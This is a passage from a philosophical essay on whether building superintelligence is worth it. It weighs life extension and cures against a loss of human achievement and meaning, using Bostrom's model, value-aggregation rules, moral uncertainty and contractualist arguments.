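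A long life also depends on avoiding disasters. If the world faced a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone, and superintelligence could not reduce it, people who never aged would live about 580 more years on average instead of 1,400. Bostrom expects superintelligence to reduce such dangers by helping to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If he is right, forgoing it would leave people exposed to them, a harm that the figures for disease do not include.

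In Bostrom's version of the model, if superintelligence is safe, delaying it by ten years cuts average remaining life from 1,400 years to about 1,100. At the world's actual death rate, the average would be nearer 1,300, because about 7 or 8 per cent of people now alive would die during the delay. Never building superintelligence would cut the average to 40. So a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if the preparation it allowed made life after superintelligence about 7 per cent better. Better schools and new customs could plausibly achieve that. Preparation could not justify a permanent ban in the same way, because no one would live in the world it was for.

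A pause could become permanent by accident, though. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to get in a little later. Even if nobody procrastinates, the healthy adults in charge might prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors might prefer the same.

### Objections to the model

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who are now alive. Haggstrom finds this striking because Bostrom became known for stressing the well-being of the vast numbers of people who might live in the far future. He suspects that Bostrom wants to publish reckless conclusions while being able to say that he isn't recommending them. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and he left the interests of future generations for later work. He has since told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting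 view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixture of views.

Most critics who want future people counted are worried that extinction would prevent them from existing, and that worry disappears if superintelligence is safe. But counting future people also strengthens the case for forgoing superintelligence to preserve meaning. Suppose the Earth has room for eight billion people, whether or not they age. One person who lives for 1,400 years then takes the place of twenty people who live for 70 years each, and the total number of years lived is the same. If only that total and the quality of the years matter, longer lives add nothing, and any fall in quality counts against superintelligence.

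This result depends on a fixed population. If superintelligence allowed ten times as many people to live, perhaps by settling other planets, the quality of life would have to fall below a tenth of its present level before never building was the better choice. Some people may also think death is bad for more than the years it removes, because it ends marriages and friendships and leaves people grieving. Considering only existing people, as the model does, makes life extension more valuable, while considering everyone who might ever live makes population size matter most.

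Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Bostrom does consider how much people care about each other, but thinks the effects roughly cancel, since the old care about their grandchildren and the young care about their grandparents. This does not cover a mathematician who wants people to go on proving theorems after her death. She could live a long and pleasant life and still not get what she wanted, so a measure of her quality of life would not fully capture her loss. Many patients, however, have strong preferences in favor of building superintelligence.

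Another objection is that Bostrom barely estimates the chance of extending life without superintelligence. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if we were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years without it, because most of us would still be alive. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although he models progress in safety research in several phases. When critics pointed this out, he replied that longevity research had been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also agreed that preserving people's bodies at very low temperatures could in principle help, but noted that hardly anyone chooses it.

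The missing probability is easy to add to the arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that people now alive would get 1,400-year lives without superintelligence. If they otherwise have 40 years, the threshold without discounting becomes

(40(1 − *p*) + 1,400*p*) / 1,400.

A 5 per cent chance raises it from about 3 per cent to 8 per cent, a 20 per cent chance to 22 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to 51 per cent. An objector who is optimistic about ordinary longevity research therefore has a much better case than one who is not. But someone who opposes superintelligence partly because they think ageing gives life its shape cannot welcome the same breakthrough from another source.

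Some people believe that about seventy years is enough and that living longer adds little once a life is complete, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. If they are right, superintelligence would benefit health mainly by saving people who would otherwise die young, and for everyone else even a small loss of meaning might outweigh the medical benefit. Bostrom replies that they are probably picturing old age as it is now, with illness, loneliness and failing abilities. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If sick people that old value their time so much, healthy people of the same age would probably not feel that their lives were complete.

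The hardest objection is to adding up years across people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of universal death can also stand for the fraction of people whom superintelligence would kill. His simplest model would therefore count it as an improvement to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each, because that averages 42 years per person, compared with 40 without superintelligence. Critics find this abhorrent. Bostrom replies that the model was meant to show only what raises average life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He adds that killing a random group of people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, even if the numbers are the same.

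These replies rebut the charge that Bostrom would approve of the killing, but they involve conceding that a higher average cannot settle the matter. A higher average cannot settle the question of meaning either. Suppose superintelligence gave one person in ten another 1,400 excellent years and left the other nine with 40 years that were worth nothing to them. The average would be 140 good years instead of 40, so launching would score higher in the model. The thresholds in the table are therefore most useful if gains and losses fall on roughly the same people.

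### Lost discovery

A ban would also deprive people of knowledge, some of which is valuable for more than curing disease. Charles Darwin never understood how parents pass traits to their offspring, although Gregor Mendel had published the essential experiments in 1866, sixteen years before Darwin died. If someone had shown him Mendel's paper, Darwin would have lost the chance to solve the problem himself, but he would presumably have been delighted. If knowledge has value no matter who finds it, people are worse off for every year they go without an answer that a superintelligence could have given them.

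The objection that only finding the answer matters seems too strong, because historians and scientists spend most of their time learning what other people have found, and they don't think it is worthless. A more modest objection is that understanding matters more than having an answer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, checking far more cases than a person could comfortably follow. Many mathematicians were disappointed because the proof showed that the theorem was true but gave them little idea why. A superintelligence that did what we want could explain its discoveries, but some might still be beyond us.

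To compare the two goods, let *v* be the value of knowing a result for a year, *T* the number of years by which a superintelligence would find it sooner, and *a* the value of a human being's achievement in finding it first. For that result, forgoing superintelligence is better only if

*a* > *vT*.

This favours human discovery when people are close to an answer. If a doctoral student would finish a proof next year, the machine would save a year of waiting but deprive her of the achievement, which may well matter more. For a question that would take people three centuries to answer, using the machine is more likely to be the better choice, because none of us would live to see a human answer, although some future person would lose the chance to find it.

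There may also be truths that people would never discover on their own. For these truths, *T* has no limit, and *a* is zero because there is no human achievement to protect. A ban would keep them from us without preserving anyone's chance to find them. The same applies to any disease that only a superintelligence could cure. An objector could propose that a superintelligence disclose only such discoveries and leave the rest to people, but people would have to trust its judgement about what they could never have found.

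## How achievement and meaning weigh against large gains in welfare

We can weigh the value of a human discovery against the years people would have waited for it only if both can be measured on the same scale, which a value pluralist can't assume. Someone may accept that superintelligence would spare people a great deal of illness and also take away much of what they now achieve, but not know how to compare the two. They need a rule for combining them, and philosophers have proposed several.

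An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose we score three futures for welfare and for achievement:

| Future | Welfare | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Never building superintelligence | 50 | 10 |
| Building it under a limit that holds | 80 | 9 |
| Building it without restrictions | 100 | 2 |

Under the limit, people give up some cures so that they can still do research that others need. Without restrictions, people still have games, hobbies and what they do for friends and family. The achievement score also represents the meaning that comes from giving people something they would otherwise lack, since achievement and this kind of meaning would mostly rise and fall together.

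The table has no row for enhancement because supporters and critics of enhancement disagree about whether an implant's work counts as the person's own. Enhanced people might score far above 10 on achievement if it does, but little more than 2 if it counts as the machine's.

A theory with only one basic good would not need a rule for combining values. *Value theory* (2014), an essay on Thomas Hurka's website, finds no persuasive reason to prefer such simple theories and argues that a great many things are plausibly good in themselves. Hurka takes the best things to be pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, according to a review of his book *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Superintelligence would probably add to pleasure and knowledge and need not reduce virtue or friendship. So on Hurka's list, someone who objects to superintelligence because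 it threatens achievement is defending one good in five, and has to show that it matters a great deal.

### Sums and ceilings

The simplest rule adds the two scores after giving achievement a weight:

value = *W* + *aA*,

where *W* is welfare, *A* is achievement and *a* is the number of points of welfare that one point of achievement is worth. Unrestricted development comes out best if *a* is below about 2.9, the limit if *a* is between 2.9 and 30, and forgoing superintelligence if *a* is above 30.

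The weight *a* is easier to judge when applied to all the achievement in a world without superintelligence. At a weight of 30, those 10 points of achievement are worth 300 points of welfare, or six times all the health, long life and comfort that people would have in that world. Someone who thought achievement was worth four times as much as everything else would still prefer the limit. At a weight of 2.9, all that achievement is worth slightly less than three-fifths of the welfare. Many sensible people would put it lower, so under this rule they have a reason to build superintelligence without restrictions.

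A weighted sum gives each point of welfare the same value however much people already have. Bostrom's "full cup" view denies this about length of life, and we could deny it about welfare in general by setting a ceiling, *c*, above which more welfare adds nothing:

value = min(*W*, *c*) + *aA*.

With the ceiling at 60, limiting superintelligence's role is better than unrestricted development at any positive weight, because the extra welfare no longer counts. Forgoing superintelligence is now best if *a* is above 10, instead of 30. A low ceiling on welfare therefore strengthens the objection considerably.

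Whether there is such a ceiling depends on the kind of welfare. An extra hour of pleasure may add very little to the life of someone who is already happy. It is much harder to believe that curing a painful disease adds nothing just because the world already has enough welfare, and much of what superintelligence offers is relief of that kind.

Achievement might also stop adding value once a society has enough of it. If limiting superintelligence's role leaves people with enough, then never building it gives up 30 points of welfare for no benefit, however heavily achievement is weighted.

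### Values that need each other

Another rule multiplies the scores. Forgoing superintelligence then gets 500, limiting its role 720 and unrestricted development 200, so the limit scores highest. Each value matters more when the other is plentiful. In the unrestricted future, one more point of achievement adds 100 to the total, while one more point of welfare adds only 2. The rule reflects the idea that health is worth less to people who have nothing to do with it, and that accomplishments are little comfort to someone in constant pain.

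Welfare and achievement don't have to be equally important for the limit to come out best. If the value is *W* × *Aᵇ*, where a larger *b* gives achievement more influence, the limit is best for any *b* between about 0.15 and 4.5.

Multiplication implies that a life with almost no welfare has almost no value, which not everyone will accept. Vincent van Gogh was ill and miserable for much of his life, and few people would say that his life was therefore worth next to nothing. Matthew Hammerton's *Well-Being and Meaning in Life* offers a way to explain this, starting from Hurka's idea that the balance between the goods in a life matters as well as their quantity. Hammerton compares an exceptional moral leader who has little time for learning, art or friends with someone who does moderately well at all of them. Even if the two lives contain the same total of good things, the second seems to go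 better for the person living it.

Hammerton then proposes that balance matters for how well a life goes but not for how meaningful it is, which depends only on the quantity of goods that make a life significant and have a good effect on the world. His main example is Charles Darwin, whose scientific work dulled his taste for poetry. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought nobody would wish *On the Origin of Species* unwritten so that Darwin could go on enjoying Wordsworth. Darwin reportedly told a daughter that if he lived again he would read a few lines of poetry every day. Hammerton thinks both were right, Rashdall about the meaning of Darwin's life and Darwin about how well it went for him.

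If so, the objection to superintelligence could be right that people's lives would lose meaning but wrong that they would go worse overall. A Darwin born after superintelligence could read poetry every morning and see more of his children, but he couldn't change biology. His life would be less meaningful and perhaps better for him. Hammerton counts knowledge and achievement as parts of a person's good, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the view that only health and comfort make a life good.

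An objector can also argue that a life full of comfort with hardly any achievement is unbalanced. But a strict preference for balance could imply that extra welfare makes a life worse. Hammerton mentions someone who would prefer 5 units of each of two goods to 5 of one and 10 of the other, but he doesn't decide whether such a preference can be justified. Under this preference, a cure could make a patient's life worse unless she also achieved more. The product rule avoids this because more welfare never lowers the product.

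### Ross's ranking

If achievement has lexical priority over welfare, forgoing superintelligence is the better choice, because it scores 10 on achievement and limiting superintelligence scores 9. The 30 points of welfare that the limit would add make no difference. If the limit also scored 10, its higher welfare would break the tie. Under the rule most favourable to achievement, the choice therefore depends on a one-point difference, and nobody could measure a civilisation's achievements precisely enough to be sure of that.

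The British philosopher W. D. Ross is the best-known defender of a ranking like this. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he thought it likely that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". According to Skelton's *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* (2024), Ross recognised four goods in that book (virtue, knowledge, justice and pleasure) and put virtue infinitely above the rest.

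An objector to superintelligence can't simply use this ranking, because Ross thought virtue consists in having good motives. People could be as kind and honest as ever after machines had taken over medicine and physics. If the futures being compared were equal in virtue, welfare could help decide between them, and Ross's ranking would give achievement no special protection. He also thought that knowledge shares virtue's high rank when it satisfies a desire for knowledge, and a superintelligence could supply plenty of such knowledge.

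Ross's *The Foundations of Ethics* (1939) is more useful to the objector. It ranks intellectual and artistic activity among the highest goods, alongside virtue, so what matters is that people think and create, regardless of who gets the result first. Ross argued that we admire such activity, whereas pleasure is only something we may properly be satisfied with. The philosopher David Phillips asks why this difference should make virtue and knowledge greater goods than pleasure when we are deciding what to bring about.

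Skelton examines two arguments Ross gave for ranking virtue above pleasure. Ross observed that people often feel a duty to improve their character but rarely feel one to get pleasure for themselves. Skelton replies that this doesn't show virtue is infinitely better, and that people do seem to have a duty to prevent their own serious suffering. Ross also argued that if enough pleasure could outweigh a loss of virtue, then a sufficiently intense pleasure in cruelty would be good on the whole. Skelton answers, following Hurka, that each additional unit of pleasure may be worth less than the one before, so that the total never gets high enough to make cruelty good. A ceiling on the value of pleasure would solve Ross's problem without making virtue infinitely valuable.

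Skelton's most damaging objection concerns pain. He imagines someone who could lie to get spare medicine that would prevent a serious illness, but whose character would decline very slightly as a result. Lying seems reasonable here, but Ross has to deny this because he ranked virtue above avoiding pain as well as above pleasure. Ross's contemporary G. E. Moore thought pain is much worse than pleasure is good, which would allow virtue to outrank every pleasure without outranking every pain.

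An objector to superintelligence could make a similar compromise, giving achievement priority over comfort and entertainment but not over relief from disease. This is probably the most defensible version of the ranking, and it supports limiting AI by domain.

Even giving great goods priority over comfort may be a mistake when a life also contains great evils. Derek Parfit suggested giving lexical priority to "the best things in life". *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* replies that a life barely worth living may contain the best things if it also contains enough suffering. A rule that counted only great achievements could therefore rank a wretched society with a few masterpieces above a happy one without them.

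### Whether the limit or the ban would last

Suppose the limit, so far treated as certain to hold, has an even chance of collapsing into unrestricted development. Its average score is then 90 for welfare and 5.5 for achievement. Under a weighted sum, forgoing superintelligence now beats it if *a* is above about 8.9 instead of 30. This weight is much easier to accept, because it makes all the achievement in a world without superintelligence worth less than twice as much as that world's welfare. Even a one-in-ten chance of collapse lowers the threshold from 30 to about 19.

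But a ban can fail too. If a ban is as likely to last as the limit, and its failure also leads to unrestricted development, the threshold goes back to 30. The table shows the best option under several rules.

| Rule | Limit sure to last | Limit has an even chance | Limit and ban each have an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *a* = 2 | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Weighted sum, *a* = 10 | Limit | Forgoing | Limit |
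| Ceiling of 60 on welfare, *a* = 5 | Limit | Forgoing | Limit |
| Product | Limit | Forgoing | Limit |
| Lexical priority for achievement | Forgoing | Forgoing | Forgoing |

In the three middle rows, the rule stays the same and the best policy changes with the chance that each policy lasts. Only a very low weight or an absolute priority makes the forecast irrelevant, and the absolute priority doesn't always manage it. Let *p* be the chance that the limit lasts and *q* the chance that the ban does. Compared with unrestricted development, the limit gains

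*p*(7*a* − 20)

on average, and the ban gains

*q*(8*a* − 50).

As *a* gets very large, the constants stop mattering and the comparison depends on whether 7*p* is greater than 8*q*. If the ban is less than seven-eighths as likely to last as the limit, no weight on achievement makes the ban better. For example, if the limit has a 60 per cent chance of lasting and the ban has a 50 per cent chance, their average achievement scores are 6.2 and 6, so someone who gave achievement lexical priority would choose the limit.

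Two people who disagree sharply about the value of achievement could therefore agree on a policy if they agreed about enforcement. The evidence on enforcement is mixed, because a ban is easier to police than a limit but more fragile.

The arithmetic leaves out partial or delayed failure. A limit that collapsed in only some fields would leave people with an achievement score somewhere between 2 and 9. A ban that failed after fifty years would still have preserved human research for that time. In both cases, the failing policy looks better than it does in the table.

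### Enough achievement

Some philosophers think a good has priority over others only when there is enough of it. The Oxford philosopher James Griffin suggested that fifty years at a very high level of well-being could outrank any number of years barely worth living. At that level, people have satisfying relationships, understand something of what makes life worthwhile, appreciate great beauty and have the chance to accomplish something. Parfit made a similar comparison between a Century of Ecstasy and a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes.

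*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) distinguishes two versions of the idea. One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and *weakly superior* if enough of it is better than any amount of the other. Lexical priority implies strong superiority, while Griffin's claim requires only weak superiority.

We could turn Griffin's claim into a rule by requiring a minimum level of achievement and then choosing the future with the most welfare. A minimum of 1 favors unrestricted development, 5 favors limiting superintelligence's role, and 9.5 favors forgoing it. Griffin doesn't say where his level would fall on this scale, but his list suggests that it need not be very high. Relationships, understanding and the appreciation of beauty could all survive superintelligence, so only the chance to accomplish something is seriously threatened.

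John Stuart Mill would have settled such questions by asking people who had experienced both goods. If they would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of the other, he thought the first was superior in quality. Nobody has lived with superintelligence yet, so nobody can judge in this way. Go players come closest because AI already plays their game better than they do, and they disagree with one another.

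#### The sequence argument

A puzzle arises if we move from the superior good to the inferior one in small steps. Suppose that fifty years with forty hours a week of work that other people need would be better than any number of pleasant years without such work. If we cut that work by half an hour a week at a time, we reach zero in eighty steps.

If extra years could make up for the lost half-hour at every step, some number of years at 39.5 hours a week would be as good as the fifty years at 40. Some larger number at 39 hours would be as good as those, and so on down to zero. A long enough life without such work would then be at least as good as the original fifty years, which contradicts the starting claim. So if that claim is true, there must be a step, perhaps from 12 hours to 11.5, at which enough years of the better kind are better than any number of the slightly worse kind. This seems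 an implausibly large difference for half an hour a week to make.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove the general result, assuming that we can compare any two options and that the comparisons are consistent. But in an earlier paper, *Millian superiorities* (2005), they had already concluded that abrupt breaks, though unavoidable in some sense, are less drastic than other philosophers had suggested. In the example, it is enough that many years at 12 hours, rather than a single one, outrank any number of years at 11.5.

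An example from their later paper shows how this is possible. Three objects have values of 5, 3 and 2, and each further copy of an object adds half as much as the copy before, so the total values stay below 10, 6 and 4. One copy of the best object is therefore worth more than any number of the worst, even though no object has infinite value. Yet three copies of the middle object beat one copy of the best, and three copies of the worst beat one copy of the middle. Two copies of the best object are worth 7.5, more than any number of the middle one, which is the mild break the theorem requires.

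The Center for Reducing Suffering's *lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses this result to argue that small steps don't refute lexical views in general. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz leave open whether to conclude that superior goods don't exist or that superiority is a smaller difference than people assume. They think the second conclusion is easier to accept for theories that value things like excellence than for theories that value only pleasure, which slightly helps the case of someone who values achievement.

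*Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) has since made Griffin's position harder to hold. Cato assumes that replacing one part of a whole with something at least as good leaves the whole at least as good as before. Suppose that 20 pleasant years are at least as good as one year of needed work. If we replace the working years one at a time, 1,000 pleasant years are at least as good as 50 working years, and we can match any other number of working years in the same way. So if enough years of needed work outrank any number of pleasant ones, a single year of needed work must too.

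Few objectors would give up a thousand healthy years for one year of useful work. To accept that trade for fifty years of work but not for one, they must say that the worth of a year depends on the rest of the life, or that some lives cannot be compared. The first answer seems reasonable, since a person's first friend matters more than their hundredth. But it also weakens their objection, because the later years of a career may matter less than the early ones.

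#### An ordinary rate of exchange

The objector may not need to claim any kind of superiority. In Bostrom's most optimistic case, superintelligence lengthens the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, a 35-fold increase. Compounded over the eighty steps, that is about 4.5 per cent more years for each half-hour of needed work that people lose. Anyone who would demand more than that at every step should refuse the 1,400 years, even though enough extra years would persuade them to accept each loss.

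At the first step, though, a person gains 1.8 years of life (4.5 per cent of 40 years) and gives up about a thousand hours of work spread over those 40 years. That is roughly ten waking hours gained for each hour lost, and most people would accept much less. The last few weekly half-hours might be worth far more, because someone who is still needed for two hours a week has something that someone who is never needed lacks. The objection to a very long life is therefore strongest if nearly all the value of being needed lies in those last few hours. But in that case, a policy that left people with a few hours of needed work would preserve most of what they care about.

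### Achievements of different people at different times

An achievement score for a whole society depends on how we combine the achievements of billions of people, and Hurka has studied several ways to do this. If we simply add them, a vast population in which everyone completes one crossword could outrank a small one that produced Galois and Shakespeare. Parfit called the corresponding result for happiness the Repugnant Conclusion, and Hurka finds it even more repellent for achievement. Averaging avoids that result, but it makes the number of people who live good lives irrelevant.

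Hurka defends a position between the two, in which each additional achievement adds less value than the one before. He also considers Friedrich Nietzsche's view that a society should make its few most excellent members as excellent as possible. Another view he considers is the "single-peak" view, which values the first achievement of a good above any later one.

These rules have different implications for superintelligence. If we simply add up achievements, longer lives and a larger population could increase the total even if each person accomplished little in a year. On Nietzsche's view, the loss of the greatest scientists would be a disaster that no number of accomplished amateur pianists could make up for. The single-peak view would count against a machine that made every new discovery before we could, but past achievements, such as Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay's first ascent of Everest,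 would remain.

The scores of 10 for forgoing superintelligence and 9 for limiting it also depend on this choice. Suppose that in a world without superintelligence, ten of every hundred people achieve 55 points each and the other ninety achieve 5, for an average of 10. Under the limit, the leading researchers lose some of their best problems and fall to 36, while everyone else rises to 6 because of better health and less drudgery, so the average falls to 9.

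The ban protects achievement better if we average people's scores or look only at the most excellent people. The result can change if each additional unit of achievement in a person's life counts for less than the one before. For example, if we take the square root of each person's score and add up the results, the total is about 275 for the ban and 280 for the limit. Someone who gave achievement lexical priority and combined scores this way would have to choose the limit, which also provides more welfare.

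### Choices that reason may leave open

All the rules so far rank the options. Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher of law, argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One of his examples is the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. We can test for this by improving one option slightly. If the careers were equally good, a small pay rise for the lawyer would make law the better choice. Many people would still find neither career better after the pay rise, so the careers weren't equal.

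Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that the options in a hard choice can be comparable and yet "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Reason doesn't require either option, and in her later work she argues that people can give themselves a reason for one by committing to it. Her account suggests that machines should leave some decisions to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* similarly says that it may be rational to choose any of several trade-offs between one's own perfection and other people's.

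If achievement and welfare are like this, a society might act permissibly whether it builds superintelligence or never does. Conti and Bostrom could then disagree without either being mistaken.

This doesn't make every choice permissible. Suppose reasonable people could give achievement any weight from 1 to 20 in the weighted sum, and an option is permissible if it comes out best at one of those weights. Unrestricted development and a reliable limit are then both permissible, but forgoing superintelligence isn't, because it comes out best only at weights above 30. If the limit has only a 50% chance of lasting and a ban on superintelligence is certain to hold, all three become permissible. Which options are permissible therefore depends partly on how likely the limit is to last.

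Raz also argued that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something, so a person who would consider selling a friendship doesn't understand what friendship is. An objector might feel the same about giving up a civilisation's scholarship for comfort. But the argument is weaker when the gain is life and health. A man who misses his best friend's wedding to take his child to hospital has compared the two, and this doesn't show that he misunderstands friendship.

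Leaving choices open has a practical danger too. A country could replace a ban with a limit, and later replace the limit with a new ban, with slightly worse hospitals than under the first. If a small change doesn't settle a choice between options on a par, each step is permissible, but the country ends up worse off than when it started. To avoid this, a society has to remember its earlier choices and refuse any option worse than one it gave up.

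### Choosing without knowing which rule is right

Most people who think about these rules will remain unsure which is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. It differs from parity because there may be a right answer they haven't found.

Suppose someone gives 40 per cent credence to a weighted sum with a weight of 2 on achievement, 25 per cent to a weighted sum with a weight of 10, and 35 per cent to lexical priority for achievement. If a limit on superintelligence's role is sure to last, the low-weight view ranks unrestricted development first and the limit second. The high-weight view ranks the limit first. The lexical view ranks never building superintelligence first and the limit second.

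If she acts on the view she finds most likely, she would choose unrestricted development of superintelligence, which she thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being the worst of the three options. If she instead compares the options in pairs, giving each view votes in proportion to her credence in it, limiting superintelligence's role beats unrestricted development by 60 to 40 and never building it by 65 to 35.

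Another approach is to average the value of each option across the views, as people do with uncertain facts. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). But the views have no common unit. If she treats lexical priority as making achievement infinitely valuable, even a 1 per cent credence in it overrides everything else she believes, which seems fanatical. She can avoid this by rescaling the views so that they have equal influence. One crude method is to score the best option on each view 1 and the worst 0, judging options on the lexical view by achievement alone. The limit then averages 0.89, forgoing superintelligence 0.5 and unrestricted development 0.4.

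If the limit has only a 50% chance of lasting but a ban would certainly hold, the two methods give different results. The high-weight view now ranks the ban first, so the ban beats the limit by 60 to 40 in the vote. The limit still wins on the rescaled average, by 0.64 to 0.5. If the ban is as likely to fail as the limit, the limit wins by both methods.

Bostrom has suggested imagining a "moral parliament", in which delegates represent each view in proportion to our credence in it and bargain. Bargaining allows for compromises that voting on three fixed options doesn't. Delegates who care mostly about welfare would insist on AI in medicine, where the gains are largest, but would lose little by keeping it out of history and philosophy. Delegates who care most about achievement would reluctantly accept AI in medicine, and in return they would probably demand strict enforcement of the limits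 everywhere else.

Stricter enforcement could be worth some loss of welfare. Suppose stricter rules reduce welfare under the limit by 10 points but raise the limit's chance of lasting from 50 to 90 per cent. On the high-weight view, the stricter limit scores 156, compared with 145 for the looser limit and 150 for the ban. A majority that had preferred the ban to the looser limit would then prefer the stricter limit to the ban, by 65 to 35.

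## Whose claims count, and who may decide

A total score for a society can hide who gains and who loses. Superintelligence may save a woman who might otherwise die of motor neurone disease, but it may also take away the work a historian loves, and with it the main purpose of her days. Keeping the historian's work wouldn't compensate the woman for dying, so a higher total doesn't settle what we owe either of them.

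The two groups overlap, since the historian will probably fall ill one day too. But some people have much more at stake on one side than on the other, and whoever banned or launched superintelligence would be deciding for all of them.

### The transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known argument against simply adding up everyone's gains and losses, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's example. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, we would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if we wait.

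Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism, his theory of right and wrong, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object to a principle only because of how it affects a single person. Each viewer would miss fifteen minutes of football, which is a much weaker complaint than Jones's, and the viewers can't combine their complaints into a stronger one.

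If the people who would lose meaning are like the viewers, there is no case for a ban. But losing the central purpose of a life is far worse than missing part of a match. A commenter under Bertram's post also pointed out that Jones needs saving from harm, while the viewers only miss a benefit. The historian differs from the viewers in this way too, because superintelligence would take away something she already has.

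Scanlon's method still seems to favour the patient. Dying at forty is worse than losing a vocation at forty, since someone who dies loses the vocation as well. If we compare people only one at a time, a single preventable death outweighs any number of lost vocations.

Derek Parfit thought that comparing complaints one person at a time went wrong when the smaller loss was nearly as bad as the larger one. In a case based on his work, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest complaint, but it is hard to believe that we should therefore let the million suffer. So the objector needs to show that losing a life's purpose is bad enough, compared with dying, for the number of people affected to matter.

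### When smaller claims count

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve offers a rule for deciding what is close enough. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), he observes that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would save the one rather than spare any number a very minor harm. He proposes that a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and that we should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, giving stronger claims more weight.

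Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, adds a test for whether a smaller claim counts against a larger one. We imagine having the smaller claim and being as selfish as morality allows, then ask whether we could put it ahead of a stranger's larger claim. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend his money on preventing that instead of saving a stranger's life, so claims to avoid paraplegia count against claims to be saved from death. He may not spend it on avoiding a headache instead, so no number of headaches outweighs a death.

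In an online survey of 532 people, 64 per cent gave the pair of answers that this rule implies. Another 31 per cent would save the life in both cases. Most respondents were philosophy students in London or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so we can infer little from the survey about everyone else.

Suppose a cancer researcher could save one stranger only by permanently giving up research. We would admire her if she did it, but many of us would not say she had to. Scanlon's principle of rescue requires only slight or moderate sacrifices, although Elizabeth Ashford has argued that contractualism demands much more. If the researcher may refuse, then losing a life's central purpose can be weighed against a preventable death, and the number of people who would lose theirs matters.

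We can then try to weigh the two. Suppose superintelligence would prevent 20 million early deaths a year, about a third of all deaths. Over forty years, a ban would lead to 800 million more early deaths. If two billion people would otherwise lose the central purpose of their lives, the claims for the ban outweigh those against it only if each of those losses counts for more than two-fifths of an early death. These numbers are invented, but they show that the objector's claims can be relevant and still be outweighed.

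The rule also excludes many of the people objectors speak for. Someone who enjoys her pub quiz slightly less because a machine knows all the answers has a claim like that of the person with the headache. Billions of such claims would add nothing to the case for letting people die. The objection therefore has to rest on people who would lose as much as Lee Sedol says he lost, and nobody knows how many there would be.

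Limits by domain look better under this rule. In historical research nobody's life is at stake, so the historians' loss is weighed only against other people's curiosity. In medicine, the patients' claims are so strong that much smaller losses do not count at all.

That feature of the rule has drawn criticism. Imagine that we can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger, and that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If all three options are open, the rule may require us to prevent the paraplegias. If we can no longer save the dying person, it may require us to save the fingers. So before choosing between the paraplegias and the fingers, we would have to find out whether we could save a life that we weren't going to save anyway. Voorhoeve replies that promises work in the same way. You may refuse to lodge an asylum seeker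 because you want to live alone. But if you have promised your spare room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, though you may give it to the asylum seeker and explain this to your friend.

### Not developing a cure

In the test with the stranger, the researcher was deciding what to do with her own life. A ban goes further, because it stops other people from helping. If another doctor were about to treat the stranger, the researcher could not justifiably lock the door to keep patients needing her. On this version of the test, her claim isn't relevant.

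Defenders of a ban reply that it wouldn't withhold a cure, because the cure doesn't exist. A pharmacist who keeps a drug from a dying patient has withheld it, but a chemist who becomes a teacher hasn't withheld the drugs she might have discovered. Neither has a country that spends money on opera instead of laboratories. Societies leave many treatments undeveloped, and we don't call them killers. We also forbid some research that would save lives, such as dangerous experiments on people without their consent.

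These comparisons help the defender only up to a point. A country that declines to dig a well for a village is different from one that forbids the village to dig its own. Companies are already trying to build superintelligence, and a ban would have to stop them. The closer they were to succeeding, the more the ban would resemble withholding a drug that is already in the cupboard.

We forbid some experiments because they would wrong the people experimented on. It is harder to say that a cure wrongs the researcher who hoped to find it. If a rival laboratory publishes first, she has lost something important, but nobody has violated her rights. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who lose out in trade or examinations have no right to be spared their disappointment. The objector's best answer is that Mill's competitors could enter another trade or sit another examination. A loss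 that leaves people with almost no alternatives may give them a claim that ordinary defeat does not.

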